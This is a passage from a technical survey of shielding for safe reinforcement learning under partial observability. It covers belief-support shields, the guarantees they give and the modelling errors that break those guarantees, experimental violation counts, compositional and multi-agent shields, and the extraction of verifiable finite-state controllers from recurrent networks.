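In the cheese maze from the previous section, suppose the agent starts in cell 6, 7 or 8, which look the same. Going south could lead to a bad cell, so the shield allows only north. The agent goes north and sees that it is in cell 1, the western corner. It may now go east or south. Going south returns it to cell 6, which is harmless because its position is now known and it can go north again. If it later enters cell 7 from cell 3, the shield allows south, even though it blocked south in cell 6 after the same observation. The network therefore needs no memory to stay safe. It may still need memory to do the task well, and the designer can give it the support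 as an extra input.

Some shields let the agent choose first and replace the choice if it is unsafe, instead of masking unsafe actions beforehand. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but the learner may credit the reward to an action that the environment never received. Masking requires an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as many do, and the agent then learns as it would in any environment with fewer actions.

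### What the theorems guarantee

A policy is admissible if it takes only allowed actions. Carr and colleagues state that every admissible policy avoids the bad states, which can be shown by a short induction. If the initial support is in W, then at the start the true state is in the tracked support and the tracked support is in W. Both remain true after every step, because the update keeps every state that the environment could have moved to, and the shield allows an action only if all the supports that could follow are in W. No support in W contains a bad state, so the agent never enters one.

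The argument does not depend on how the policy chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers an untrained network with random weights and a network whose weights change after every episode. This makes training safe. Carr and colleagues therefore define their problem as a requirement on the whole sequence of policies that training produces, not only the last one.

Avoidance alone does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal, so a second theorem adds a condition called fairness. A policy is fair if, in any situation it visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. Every policy that is fair and admissible reaches the goal with probability one.

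The previous section showed this for an agent that picks at random among the allowed actions. More generally, a fair policy takes every allowed action infinitely often from each support that the agent visits infinitely often, so with probability one every possible outcome of those actions also occurs infinitely often. No allowed action can therefore lead out of the set of supports visited infinitely often. The region is productive, meaning that from each of its supports some sequence of allowed actions can lead to the goal. That sequence cannot leave the set, so the set contains the goal.

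A policy that gives every allowed action a fixed positive probability is fair, and Junges and colleagues remark that most reinforcement learning policies are of this kind. That fits agents that are still exploring, but after training, engineers often run an agent that always takes its highest-rated action. Such an agent is not fair in general, and behind a shield it could cycle through safe states forever without reaching its goal. It would still never enter a bad state, because avoidance does not depend on fairness.

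The second theorem also does not bound the number of steps, so a fair agent may take thousands to reach a goal that a good policy reaches in ten. Carr and colleagues note that shields for a fixed horizon or a cost limit also exist and do bound the number of steps.

### What the model has to get right

Neither proof uses probabilities or rewards, so a partial model that lists the transitions is enough. How accurate that list must be depends on the guarantee.

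For a reach-avoid shield, the list of possible transitions has to be exact. For a shield that only has to avoid bad states, the list must contain every transition that can happen, but it may also contain some that never do. Extra transitions add states to the tracked support and outcomes to the check, which makes the shield more cautious but never less safe. However, they can keep the agent from reaching the goal. Suppose the only way to the goal is through a door that is welded shut, but in the model a push sometimes opens it. The region will include the cell in front of the door because the model contains a path from there to the goal, so the agent will stay safe but keep pushing the door forever.

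A missing transition is more serious, because it invalidates the proof that the agent avoids traps. Take a row of four cells, walled in except for an exit south of cell 3. Cell 4 is a trap. The agent starts in cell 1 and observes only whether it is in the trap, at the exit or in neither. As in the Obstacle problem, each move takes it one cell or, with probability 0.1, two. Suppose the modeller leaves out the two-cell move.

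In the faulty model, going east twice leads from {1} to {2} and then to {3}, where the agent can leave by going south. The shield allows all of these moves. In reality, the second move can carry the agent from cell 2 into the trap. The first move can also lead to a crash. If the agent slides from cell 1 to cell 3, it sees nothing unusual, and the estimator reports {2}. The shield then allows east, and even an ordinary one-cell move ends in the trap. After the slide, the first of the two facts in the induction, that the true state is in the tracked support, no longer holds, so the shield checks the wrong cell from then on.

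Such an error can sometimes be detected in time. If the agent receives an observation that no state in the predicted support could produce, the update returns an empty set, and the designer can have the agent stop. In this example, the only observation that contradicts the model is the one the agent receives in the trap, which is too late.

When the model includes the slide, going east from {1} leads to {2, 3}. The shield then allows south but blocks east, because going east again could take the agent to cell 4. If the agent slid to cell 3, going south gets it out. Otherwise it stays in cell 2 and has to go back west to try again. The agent never crashes, but each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, so getting out takes 29 moves on average.

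Carr and colleagues let the partial model differ from the real environment only in its transitions and rewards, so the modeller must get the list of possible starting states and the description of the sensors right, as well as the transitions.

### Violations during and after training

Carr and colleagues trained agents on the six grid problems of Junges and colleagues. For each problem, they used the first of the two versions in the previous section's table. Rewards were rare. In Refuel and Evade, the agent earned 10 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. In Avoid, it earned 1,000 for reaching the goal, lost 1,000 if a patrol caught it, and lost 1 for each step. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, or 350 in Evade.

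The five algorithms were:

- **REINFORCE**, which waits until an episode ends and then makes the actions that preceded a high total reward more likely;
- **PPO**, which works in a similar way but limits how much the policy can change in one update;
- **DQN** and **double DQN**, which estimate the future reward of each action;
- **discrete SAC**, which also rewards the policy for staying random, and which had a recurrent network as memory.

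The researchers trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the other algorithms for 100,000 steps. They ran agents with and without the shield, and gave them either the raw observation or the belief support as input.

They report safety violations for REINFORCE. The counts are averages over the six problems, and an episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
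|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes contained a violation. If the second column is also out of 5,000 episodes, as the paper's caption suggests, the trained agents still violated the specification in about one in five episodes.

The theorem predicts the zeros, so they mainly confirm that the program works. The same software, Storm, supplied the model, the estimator and the shield, so the partial model matched the simulated environment exactly. The experiment did not test what happens when a transition is missing from the model.

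The results for unshielded agents depend on the rewards. In Refuel and Evade, the only penalty for a violation was losing the chance to earn a reward of 10. Heavier penalties might have led to fewer violations, but an agent would still have had to commit some to learn what was penalized.

### Faster learning when rewards are rare

In most of these problems, the shield sped up learning, although removing options could have slowed it. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. A new learner acts almost at random, so with a shield it finds the reward much more often and can learn from it.

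The shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends, which are safe places from which it can no longer reach the goal. Carr and colleagues give the example of an agent that can enter one of three regions. The first is a dead end, the second always leads to the goal, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. A random agent explores the second region in only a third of its episodes and may take a long time to discover the problems with the other two. A reach-avoid shield lets the agent enter only the second region.

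Learners that don't use the model can end up with policies that earn very little reward. In Avoid, REINFORCE learned to stay in a corner that the patrols could not reach. It lost one point for each step of the episode and finished with −100, while the best policy earned 991.

Hidden information seems to cause most of this difficulty. When the agents could see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six problems, even without a shield. Adding rewards for getting closer to the target sped up early learning but could harm the final result, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks.

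Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer another reason why masks may help. When an action is bad in the states an agent visits early, training lowers its score there. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the score also falls in states the agent has not reached, including states where that action is the right one. For a simplified network, they prove that the action's probability in those unvisited states can shrink exponentially before the agent arrives. A mask prevents this, because a blocked action causes no such updates. They experimented on games and did not use shields computed from a POMDP, so the explanation is plausible for the results of Carr and colleagues but untested on them.

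### The state estimator on its own

A designer who cannot compute a winning region can still run the state estimator and give the network the belief support. This takes much less computation because it requires no search for winning policies, and it can make learning far easier. In the light-and-junction example, the network would not have to learn to remember the light. The support also helped shielded agents. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent learned quickly when given the support, but took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn the same thing from raw observations.

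The estimator shows where the agent may be but not what an action could lead to, so it does not make the agent safe. Carr and colleagues show a DQN agent in Obstacle that received the support but had no shield. It valued going south at 784 and going west at 733. Going south was much better from some of the cells it might have been in but risked a trap from another. The agent went south twice and hit a trap.

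In a further test on Obstacle, an unshielded agent received the observation, the support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. Blocking unsafe actions apparently helps more than telling the agent which actions are unsafe, at least in training runs of this length.

The gains varied by algorithm. DQN and double DQN had trouble finding the best policy even with the shield, and the researchers suggest that these two algorithms had too little data to make use of the supports.

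### Where caution costs reward

In Evade, the shield improved the reward only marginally. A random agent reached the escape door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and in 8% with it. The random agent is fair, so by the theorem it would eventually reach the door, but 350 steps were usually not enough. A shield does not steer the agent towards the goal, and an agent that almost never receives the reward still learns slowly.

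The Evade shield also blocked little. When it ruled out one direction, the agent could usually take another that was just as good, or scan the grid to locate its pursuer. The blocked actions carried only a small risk of collision, so an unshielded agent rarely lost reward by taking them. The shield did prevent violations, but they were too rare to noticeably affect the average reward.

In Refuel, the shield could make performance worse. The rover needs lucky movements to reach the goal before its battery runs out. The shield turns it back just before it would stray too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts. An unshielded agent took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. In very short episodes, it earned more than the shielded agent, which never reached the goal. The difference faded with longer episodes.

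The row of four cells shows how large this effect can be when an episode lasts only four moves. The shielded agent has time for one attempt and gets out with probability 0.1. An unshielded agent can go east, try south and, if it is still in cell 2, go east again and then south. It gets out with probability 0.91 and crashes with probability 0.09. Which agent is better depends on how bad a crash is, and a reach-avoid specification treats a crash as infinitely bad.

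Koenighofer and colleagues measured the effect of ruling out all risk in a simulation of a delivery drone that could see its full state. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk of a collision made the drone fly around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With these shields, it learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or no shield.

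Partial observability can make a shield more cautious in two further ways. If the region is incomplete, the shield blocks some safe actions. A support also counts every possible state equally, however improbable. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that such a shield treats a state with probability 0.49 the same as one with probability 0.0001, and reports that this left no winning support in an aircraft problem with learned perception.

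### Taking the shield away

A designer might want to remove the shield after training because it is too cautious, or because the network is easier to verify on its own. But the guarantee then no longer applies, because the theorem covers policies that take only allowed actions, and the network may take other actions without the shield.

Training behind a mask never teaches the network that a blocked action is bad in that situation, so the network may end up rating that action highest. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradients for the four scores are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask blocks the third action, they become 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so the update leaves the blocked action's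 score unchanged.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents in a strategy game with a mask that blocked most rule-breaking moves. With the mask, agents scored 40 on every map. When the researchers removed it after training, the score fell to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. In a safety problem, the blocked actions are dangerous, not merely useless as they were in this game.

Carr and colleagues tried two ways of removing the shield after 1,000 episodes of shielded training. One was to switch it off suddenly and let the agent keep learning. If the table above describes these runs, all 1,867 violations occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. Agents that never had a shield violated the specification in 63% of episodes, so the shielded start helped, but not much.

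The other way was to remove the shield gradually. At each step the shield applied only with probability p, which the researchers lowered from 1 to 0 over time. The agent then occasionally took a dangerous action and received the penalty, so its network could learn about actions the shield had blocked. This produced 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards. The figure of 27 is a poor measure of the agent's own caution, because it depends on how long p stayed high. The figure of 5 is more impressive, at about one episode in a thousand if the count is again out of 5,000. But it is an average over six problems, and it would be the same if one problem had 30 violations and the others none.

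According to the paper's abstract, such agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting". The table supports only the weaker claim that they are far safer than agents trained without a shield. Gradually removing the shield also works by letting the agent make mistakes, so it is unsuitable where even one crash during training is unacceptable, unless training takes place in a simulator.

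Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) found in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that training behind a shield can leave an agent less safe than ordinary training once the shield is removed. They trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake in which each agent could see the whole board. The shield looked a limited number of steps ahead and blocked moves with too high a risk of collision. When each trained agent played 1,000 games without the shield, one that had never had a shield won 870, and one trained behind the shield won 698. In most of their experiments, the agents trained behind a shield also had more collisions.

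They also tried to teach the agent to avoid the actions the shield blocked, by subtracting 100 from its reward each time it chose one. This raised wins to 776 with a strict shield and 741 with a lenient one, still short of 870. They suggested that the penalty came too early to be informative, since it punished moves that might lead to a collision later rather than the collision itself. When they ran all four agents with a shield, each won between 906 and 925 games. They concluded that an agent trained behind a shield also needs it afterwards.

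The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the shield was removed, so the agents could adapt to acting without it, while Könighofer and colleagues tested theirs without further training. The tasks and the shields also differed. The results suggest that training after the shield is removed matters more than training before, although neither study isolated that effect.

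Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions the mask would allow, then used its predictions in place of the mask. In their main comparison, the agent scored 43.2 with the predicted masks and 43.9 with the true ones. The predicted masks were nearly as good for playing a game, but using them for safety would replace a proof with a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

### Evidence since 2023

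A 2025 follow-up, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, adds success rates. Shielded agents succeeded in 90% of runs during training and 95% after it, compared with 25% and 40% for unshielded agents. Its violation counts for the unshielded agents, 3,153 and 1,023, match those in the earlier paper, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and are not a replication.

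*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in other tasks. In one, the agent could slip into lava, and the shields allowed a risk of 0.01 or 0.001. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a task with an adversary that could catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low.

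In a later paper, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that shields usually require knowledge of the environment that is "seldom" available in practice. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples and build a shield that is safe for every set of probabilities consistent with the data. This gives a PAC guarantee for agents that see the full state.

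## Splitting a shield into parts to handle larger problems

The shields described so far depend on belief supports, and the number of supports doubles with each additional state that looks like the others. In the Obstacle problem on an 8 × 8 grid, 58 cells look alike, which gives about 2⁵⁸ supports. A 4 × 4 quarter of the grid has at most about 65,000. Several research groups have therefore split a problem into parts, computed a shield for each part and combined the results. But the combined shield may not be sound, and even a sound one may block safe policies that a single shield for the whole problem would allow.

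### Dividing the map

In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu let the designer choose the parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, as long as every state belongs to at least one part. The model of each part also includes its exits, the states outside the part that the agent can reach from it in one step. In this model, an agent that reaches an exit stays there forever, because the neighbouring part's model covers what happens next.

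Each part has its own reach-avoid specification. Its bad states are the original ones, including any among its exits. If the part contains the original goal, that remains its goal. Otherwise, the agent's goal is to leave through an exit. If the part contains none of the original starting states, the researchers add the states from which the agent can enter it and use those as starting states. The search of Junges and colleagues then computes a shield for each part, and the searches can run in parallel.

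With border states included, the model of one quarter of the 8 × 8 grid has 37 states, although the quarter has only 16 cells. Even so, the model has at most 2³⁷ supports, about two million times fewer than the whole grid.

While the agent moves, it may not know which part it is in. If B is its support and Bᵢ contains the states of B that lie in part i, the combined shield is

ν(B) = ν₁(B₁) ∩ ν₂(B₂) ∩ … ∩ νₙ(Bₙ)

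where a part with an empty Bᵢ imposes no restriction. An agent that could be on either side of a border may therefore take only the actions that both sub-shields allow.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state if the parts cover all the states and each part's model can start in every original starting state it contains. Every state an action could lead to appears in the model of the part the agent is leaving, at least as an exit. If any of those states is bad, the part's sub-shield blocks the action.

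### Stranded at the doorway

The theorem covers only the avoidance of bad states, and it does not ensure that the agent always has an allowed action. An example simplified from one in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, by Sheng, Parker and Feng, shows why this matters. A door between cells B and C joins two rooms:

```
 left room | right room
  A    B   |  C    D    X
           |  X    G
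```

The cells marked X are traps and G is the goal. A move east or west takes the robot one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. Moving south from D takes it to the goal, while moving south from C takes it into a trap. To keep things simple, the robot can see which cell it is in.

A robot in C cannot safely go south. Going east is also unsafe, because the robot might slide past D into the trap. But it can go west and try again. When it goes east from B, it usually lands in C, but one time in five it slides to D, from which it can reach the goal. Getting from C to D this way takes about 11 moves on average and never risks a trap, so one large shield allows this policy.

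Now suppose the designer splits the problem at the door. In the left room's model, C and D are exits and count as goals, so the sub-shield lets the robot go east from B, and it usually lands in C. The right room contains the real goal, so its exits do not count as goals. In its model, a robot that goes west from C stays in the left room and never reaches G. The right room's sub-shield therefore blocks west as well as east and south, and the robot has no permitted action. It has not entered a bad state, so the theorem still holds, but it must stop or act without a guarantee.

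A designer can catch this case by checking in advance that every support with which the robot can enter a part is winning there, though the theorem does not require this check. The agent can also run out of actions when its support spans two parts. As in the light-and-junction example, it may have a safe action in each of two states but none that is safe in both.

### Working backwards from the goal

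Sheng, Parker and Feng avoid the problem by computing the parts in order, starting with the one that contains the goal and then moving to its neighbours. In these neighbours, an exit counts as a goal only if the adjoining region already contains it. Whenever a region grows, the algorithm recomputes the neighbouring regions, and it stops when nothing changes.

The resulting regions together provably form a productive winning region of the whole problem, so the agent can always reach the goal. The proof requires the exits that count as goals to be winning together, as one support, because the agent may not know which of them it has reached.

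However, this method excludes the policy from the doorway example. The algorithm begins with the right room and finds that D is winning. It leaves out C because the only safe move from there leads into the left room, which has no winning region yet. When the algorithm then solves the left room, only D counts as a goal. A robot that goes east from A or B might land in C, so the algorithm leaves out A and B too, and then stops. It would add C if it already had A and B, and vice versa. The search by Junges and colleagues missed the modified lock because of the same circularity.

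Which policies a split excludes depends on where the designer makes the cut. If the left part also included C, the robot could go back and forth within one part, and the algorithm would find the policy. The method also excludes some policies that leave the agent unsure which room it is in. A support with cells deep inside two rooms does not fit into either room's model, so neither region can contain it, and the shield blocks every action that might lead to it.

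### Gains in size and time

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compared split shields with single ones on four of the grid problems from the earlier sections. They split the shield into four parts for Obstacle and Refuel, and into 16 for Evade and Intercept, one for each combination of the agent's quarter of the grid and the other robot's. The time limit was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Problem | States, whole | Seconds, one shield | States, part | Seconds, all parts |
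|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle 10 | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Obstacle 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle 20 | 401 | out of time | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel 10, 12 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel 16, 18 | 4,609 | out of time | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade 8, 2 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade 10, 2 | 16,391 | out of time | 7,121 | 1,609 |
| Intercept 10, 1 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
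| Intercept 16, 1 | 49,235 | out of time | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Splitting did not help on the smallest problems, but on larger ones the split method was usually four to eleven times faster. The number of states in the largest solvable problem grew by a factor of 1.6 in Obstacle, 3.8 in Refuel and 5.1 in Intercept. These gains are smaller than the abstract suggests when it describes the environments as "two orders of magnitude larger" than those of other methods. The split method also solved a 16 × 16 version of Evade, but the paper does not give that model's full size.

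Reinforcement learning agents with split shields committed no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during training, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95% afterwards. Splitting can also speed up training, because an agent can start some episodes in parts it would otherwise seldom reach. In the larger problems, this reduced the training needed from about 3,500 episodes to about 2,000.

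The researchers chose all the splits by hand. They suggest that clustering algorithms could instead find groups of states with few transitions between them, which should also make the combined shield less restrictive.

### Shields inside an online planner

Sheng, Parker and Feng use their shields in a planner called POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), which computes its next action while the agent is running. Before each step, it samples possible current states, called particles, and simulates thousands of futures from them. It stores the results in a search tree and takes the action with the highest average return. During the simulations, after a history h, it picks the action a with the largest value of

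V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha))

Here V(ha) is the average return so far after taking a, and N counts how often the planner has tried something. The second term gives a larger bonus to actions the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the size of that bonus.

The planner can use the shield in two ways. With prior pruning, it removes unsafe actions from the current step and then simulates as usual. With on-the-fly backtracking, it also checks every simulated step and cuts off a branch as soon as the particles there no longer form a winning support.

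Prior pruning is equally safe, but it can cause the agent to misjudge the value of its actions. Suppose the shortest route leads through a passage that the shield will block once the robot gets there. The simulations still go through the passage, so the robot heads for it and then has to turn back. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes the same criticism of methods that apply a shield outside the search.

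The table gives average returns over ten runs. For the planner without a shield, it also gives the average number of visits to unsafe states in brackets. None of the shielded planners visited an unsafe state. The researchers allowed one hour to compute each winning region.

| Problem | States | No shield | One shield, backtracking | Split, pruning | Split, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
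| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 861 (20.4) | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 742 (40.0) | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | −199 (192.1) | out of time | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks 6, 3 | 4,157 | 1,001 (0.7) | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 1,013 (0.5) | out of time | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks 9, 6 | 1.2 million | 1,008 (1.9) | out of time | −119 | 540 |

Backtracking did better than pruning in every row, often by a wide margin. The effect of splitting is less clear. With backtracking, the split shield gave a lower return than the single one on Refuel 9, 6 but a slightly higher return on Rocks 6, 3, and ten runs are too few to tell whether splitting ruled out a better policy or the difference was due to chance. On the largest problem, the split shield kept the robot safe but roughly halved its return. Shielded planners took 0.12 to 1.41 seconds per step, about the same as the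 planner without a shield.

Soundness here also depends on which states the planner samples as particles. The shield checks only those states, and Sheng, Parker and Feng acknowledge that the sample can miss an unsafe one. They start with 10,000 particles, and a sample of that size misses a state that has probability 1/10,000 37% of the time. The shield may then allow an action that is fatal in that state. A planner can avoid this by computing the full support at each step, as the state estimator in the previous section does.

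### Keeping the battery level out of the model

Including a limited resource in each state also makes a model larger, by a factor of about 100 for a battery with 100 charge levels. Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, leave the charge out of the states and let the agent observe it directly. For each support and action, their shield stores the minimum charge at which it allows the action. One number is enough because an agent with extra charge can act as if it had less.

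The algorithm calculates each threshold from the thresholds of the supports that could come next. Suppose an action uses 3 units and could lead to a support that requires 4 units or one that requires 6. Its threshold is 9, the 3 units it uses plus the larger requirement of 6. At a charging station, the battery refills before the agent moves on, so the threshold there is 0 if the capacity is at least 9. If the capacity is lower, the shield never allows the action.

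The agent must also be able to reach its goal, but at some charging stations it could survive forever without getting there. The algorithm first treats every station as usable. It then repeatedly finds these traps, stops counting them as places to recharge, and recomputes the thresholds until no traps remain. Because it discards stations instead of building up a region, it can keep two stations that depend on each other.

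Ajdarów and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, and that it is complete for policies that reach the goal with probability one, so separating the charge from the state rules out no safe policy of this kind. The shield also keeps the agent out of situations with no safe way to the goal. The proof assumes that the agent can recognise charging stations and the goal, and that it cannot go forever without using charge. The gauge may be slightly inaccurate if the agent assumes the lowest charge consistent with the reading.

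Computing the thresholds still takes exponential time in the worst case. The tests avoided that case because few states shared the same observation. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, a position reading could come from at most five cells. A model of an electric car in Manhattan had 22,434 states but only three for each observation, and its shield took 65 seconds to compute.

The shield for the underwater vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid took about eight minutes to compute. With this shield in POMCP, the vehicle never ran out of charge in 100 runs and reached its goal in 87. Without the shield, it avoided running out in 6 runs and reached the goal in 5. In the Manhattan example, the car reached its goal in 50% of runs with the shield and 56% without it. The unshielded planner reached the goal more often because it took a faster route, but the car ran out of charge in 1% of runs.

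### One shield for each agent

When several agents share an environment, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. A single shield for all of them has to cover every combination of actions, so the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reduces this computation by dividing the map among several shields. Each shield monitors the agents in its area, and an agent that crosses a border moves from one shield to the next.

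If the agents cannot communicate, each needs its own shield, and separate shields can rule out safe combinations of actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A single shield for both agents would allow the other three. Separate shields give each agent its own list of allowed actions, and since the agents choose independently, every combination of listed actions has to be safe. If the first agent may choose 0 or 1, the second may choose only 0, which excludes the safe combination (0, 1). If each agent must be safe whatever the other does, both can choose only 0.

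Adalat and colleagues recover some of the lost policies with contracts, which require each agent to follow a rule that the others can rely on. If the second agent must always choose 0, the first is free to choose 1. A program checks in advance that the rules together ensure safety and that the agents can follow them. In three of the six test environments, no set of separate shields existed without such contracts. In one of these, two agents have to stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third goes through. The agents in this work see the full state.

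Splitting a shield is harder when some agents cannot see the full state. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, describe two agents that must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, when only the first agent can tell the states apart. The shields can fix the second agent's action and let the first adapt to it, but if they fix the first agent's action, the second cannot choose correctly. Melcer and colleagues use a SAT solver to make such choices for all states at once. The general problem is undecidable, so their method, which always terminates, sometimes fails to find shields that exist.

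In one test, two agents on a 6 × 6 grid saw only the neighbouring squares unless they used a flashlight, which then took several steps to recharge. With a recharge time of three steps, agents with separate shields scored 65, or 75 if the shields also had a memory of the previous step. With a single shield that had access to the full state, they scored 85. With a recharge time of six steps, the scores were −24, 30 and 77, in the same order. Agents without shields scored about 83 in both cases but had five to eight violations per 100 episodes.

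Separate shields can also leave agents stuck, like the robot in the doorway. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) tested shields with a longer memory on agents that moved at random through small grids. Three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles collided in 97% of runs without shields and never with them. But when each agent could see only one cell in every direction, agents using the less cautious of two shield designs ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs. Agents using the more cautious design never ran out, but all three reached their targets in fewer than 1% of runs. When agents could see two cells in every direction, those using the less cautious design ran out of safe actions in only 2% of runs, and all three reached their targets in 53%.

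## Extracting a small controller from a neural network and verifying it

A shield has to cover every situation from which the agent could still be safe, and the number of these situations limits the problems that shielding can handle. Checking one fixed policy is much easier because the policy determines the agent's every choice. Only chance remains in the model, so a model checker can compute the probability that the agent reaches its goal. Several groups have therefore trained a recurrent network without a shield and checked the learned policy afterwards.

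The network is hard to verify because its memory is a vector of real numbers with infinitely many possible values. The alternative is to build a small policy that imitates the network and verify that policy instead. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) devotes a chapter to this approach and describes verifying such a network in a POMDP as hard in general.

### From a controller to a Markov chain

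The imitation is a finite-state controller. It has a finite set N of memory nodes, starts in one of them, and follows two tables:

- δ(a | n, z) is the probability of taking action a in node n after observation z.
- η(n′ | n, z) is the probability of moving from node n to node n′ after observation z.

A controller with one node is a memoryless policy. To check a controller, a program tracks the hidden state s and the memory node n together. If z is the observation in state s, the pair (s, n) changes to (s′, n′) with probability

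T(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a)

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which nobody has any choices left. It has at most |S| · |N| states. The probability V of reaching the goal is 1 in goal states and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Everywhere else it satisfies

V(s, n) = Σ T(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′)

where the sum runs over all pairs (s′, n′). This gives one linear equation for each pair, and the value of the controller is V at the starting pair. For an expected reward, each equation also contains the reward for the current step. The program can use the hidden states although the controller never sees them, so partial observability causes no further difficulty at this stage.

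The light-and-junction example from the first section shows how imitation can make a controller less safe. Suppose a network always keeps the light's color in memory. Its two-node imitation goes left in node 0 and right in node 1, but after a blue light it moves to node 1 only 96% of the time. Half of all lights are blue, so the controller crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and reaches the goal with probability 0.98. If the requirement is 0.99, the controller fails the check. A two-node controller that always moves to node 1 after a blue light would pass, so a safe controller can exist even when the extracted one fails.

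If the extracted controller passes verification, the proof covers only that controller. The network may act differently, especially after histories missing from the imitation data, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the controller instead of the network.

### The first versions

In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) designed the controller's memory by hand. The controller might, for example, move to the next memory node whenever an observation repeats. The network supplied only the action probabilities for each node and observation.

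To train the network, the researchers first computed a good policy for an agent that sees the full state. They recorded what this agent did and what an agent with a partial view would have observed, and trained the network to predict the actions from the observations. A model checker then evaluated the controller. If the controller failed this check, the model checker identified the critical states, from which the agent was too likely to fail. The researchers adjusted the action probabilities in those states, generated new training data starting from them, and retrained the network.

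They call the method sound, because the model checker does the final check on each controller, and "naturally incomplete", because the general problem is undecidable. One of their results shows this incompleteness. On a navigation problem with a 10 × 10 grid, a controller with four nodes succeeded with probability 0.85 and one with eight nodes with probability 0.81. Eight nodes can do everything that four can, so the search missed an eight-node controller at least as good as the smaller one.

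The training data contained no actions taken only to gather information, because the agent that generated it could see everything. In RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot has to test rocks before collecting them, the testing action never appeared in the data. The controllers earned between 2% and 6% less than a conventional solver's policies. On the largest version, however, they took 14 minutes to compute, while the solver's policies took more than five and a half hours.

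### Letting the network supply the memory

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) also took the controller's memory from the network. They inserted a bottleneck that passes the network's memory vector through a small number B of artificial neurons and rounds each neuron's output to −1, 0 or 1. The memory can then take at most 3ᴮ values, or 27 if B is 3. They ran the modified network in the model and recorded how the memory value changed after each action and observation. Every value that occurred became a memory node, and the recorded changes became the table of memory updates.

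When a controller fails the check, it may have too little memory to copy the network, or the network may not have learned the task. Carr, Jansen and Topcu decide between the two by measuring how random the controller's choices are in the critical states. If the controller takes action a with probability μ(a), the entropy of the choice is

H = −Σₐ μ(a) · log μ(a)

with the number of actions as the base of the logarithm, so that H is 0 for a definite choice and 1 when all actions are equally likely. If the average entropy is above a threshold, the network is probably guessing, and the method trains it on more data. If it is below the threshold, the method adds memory. (An outline early in the paper gives this rule the other way round, but the detailed description and the example both use the version given here.)

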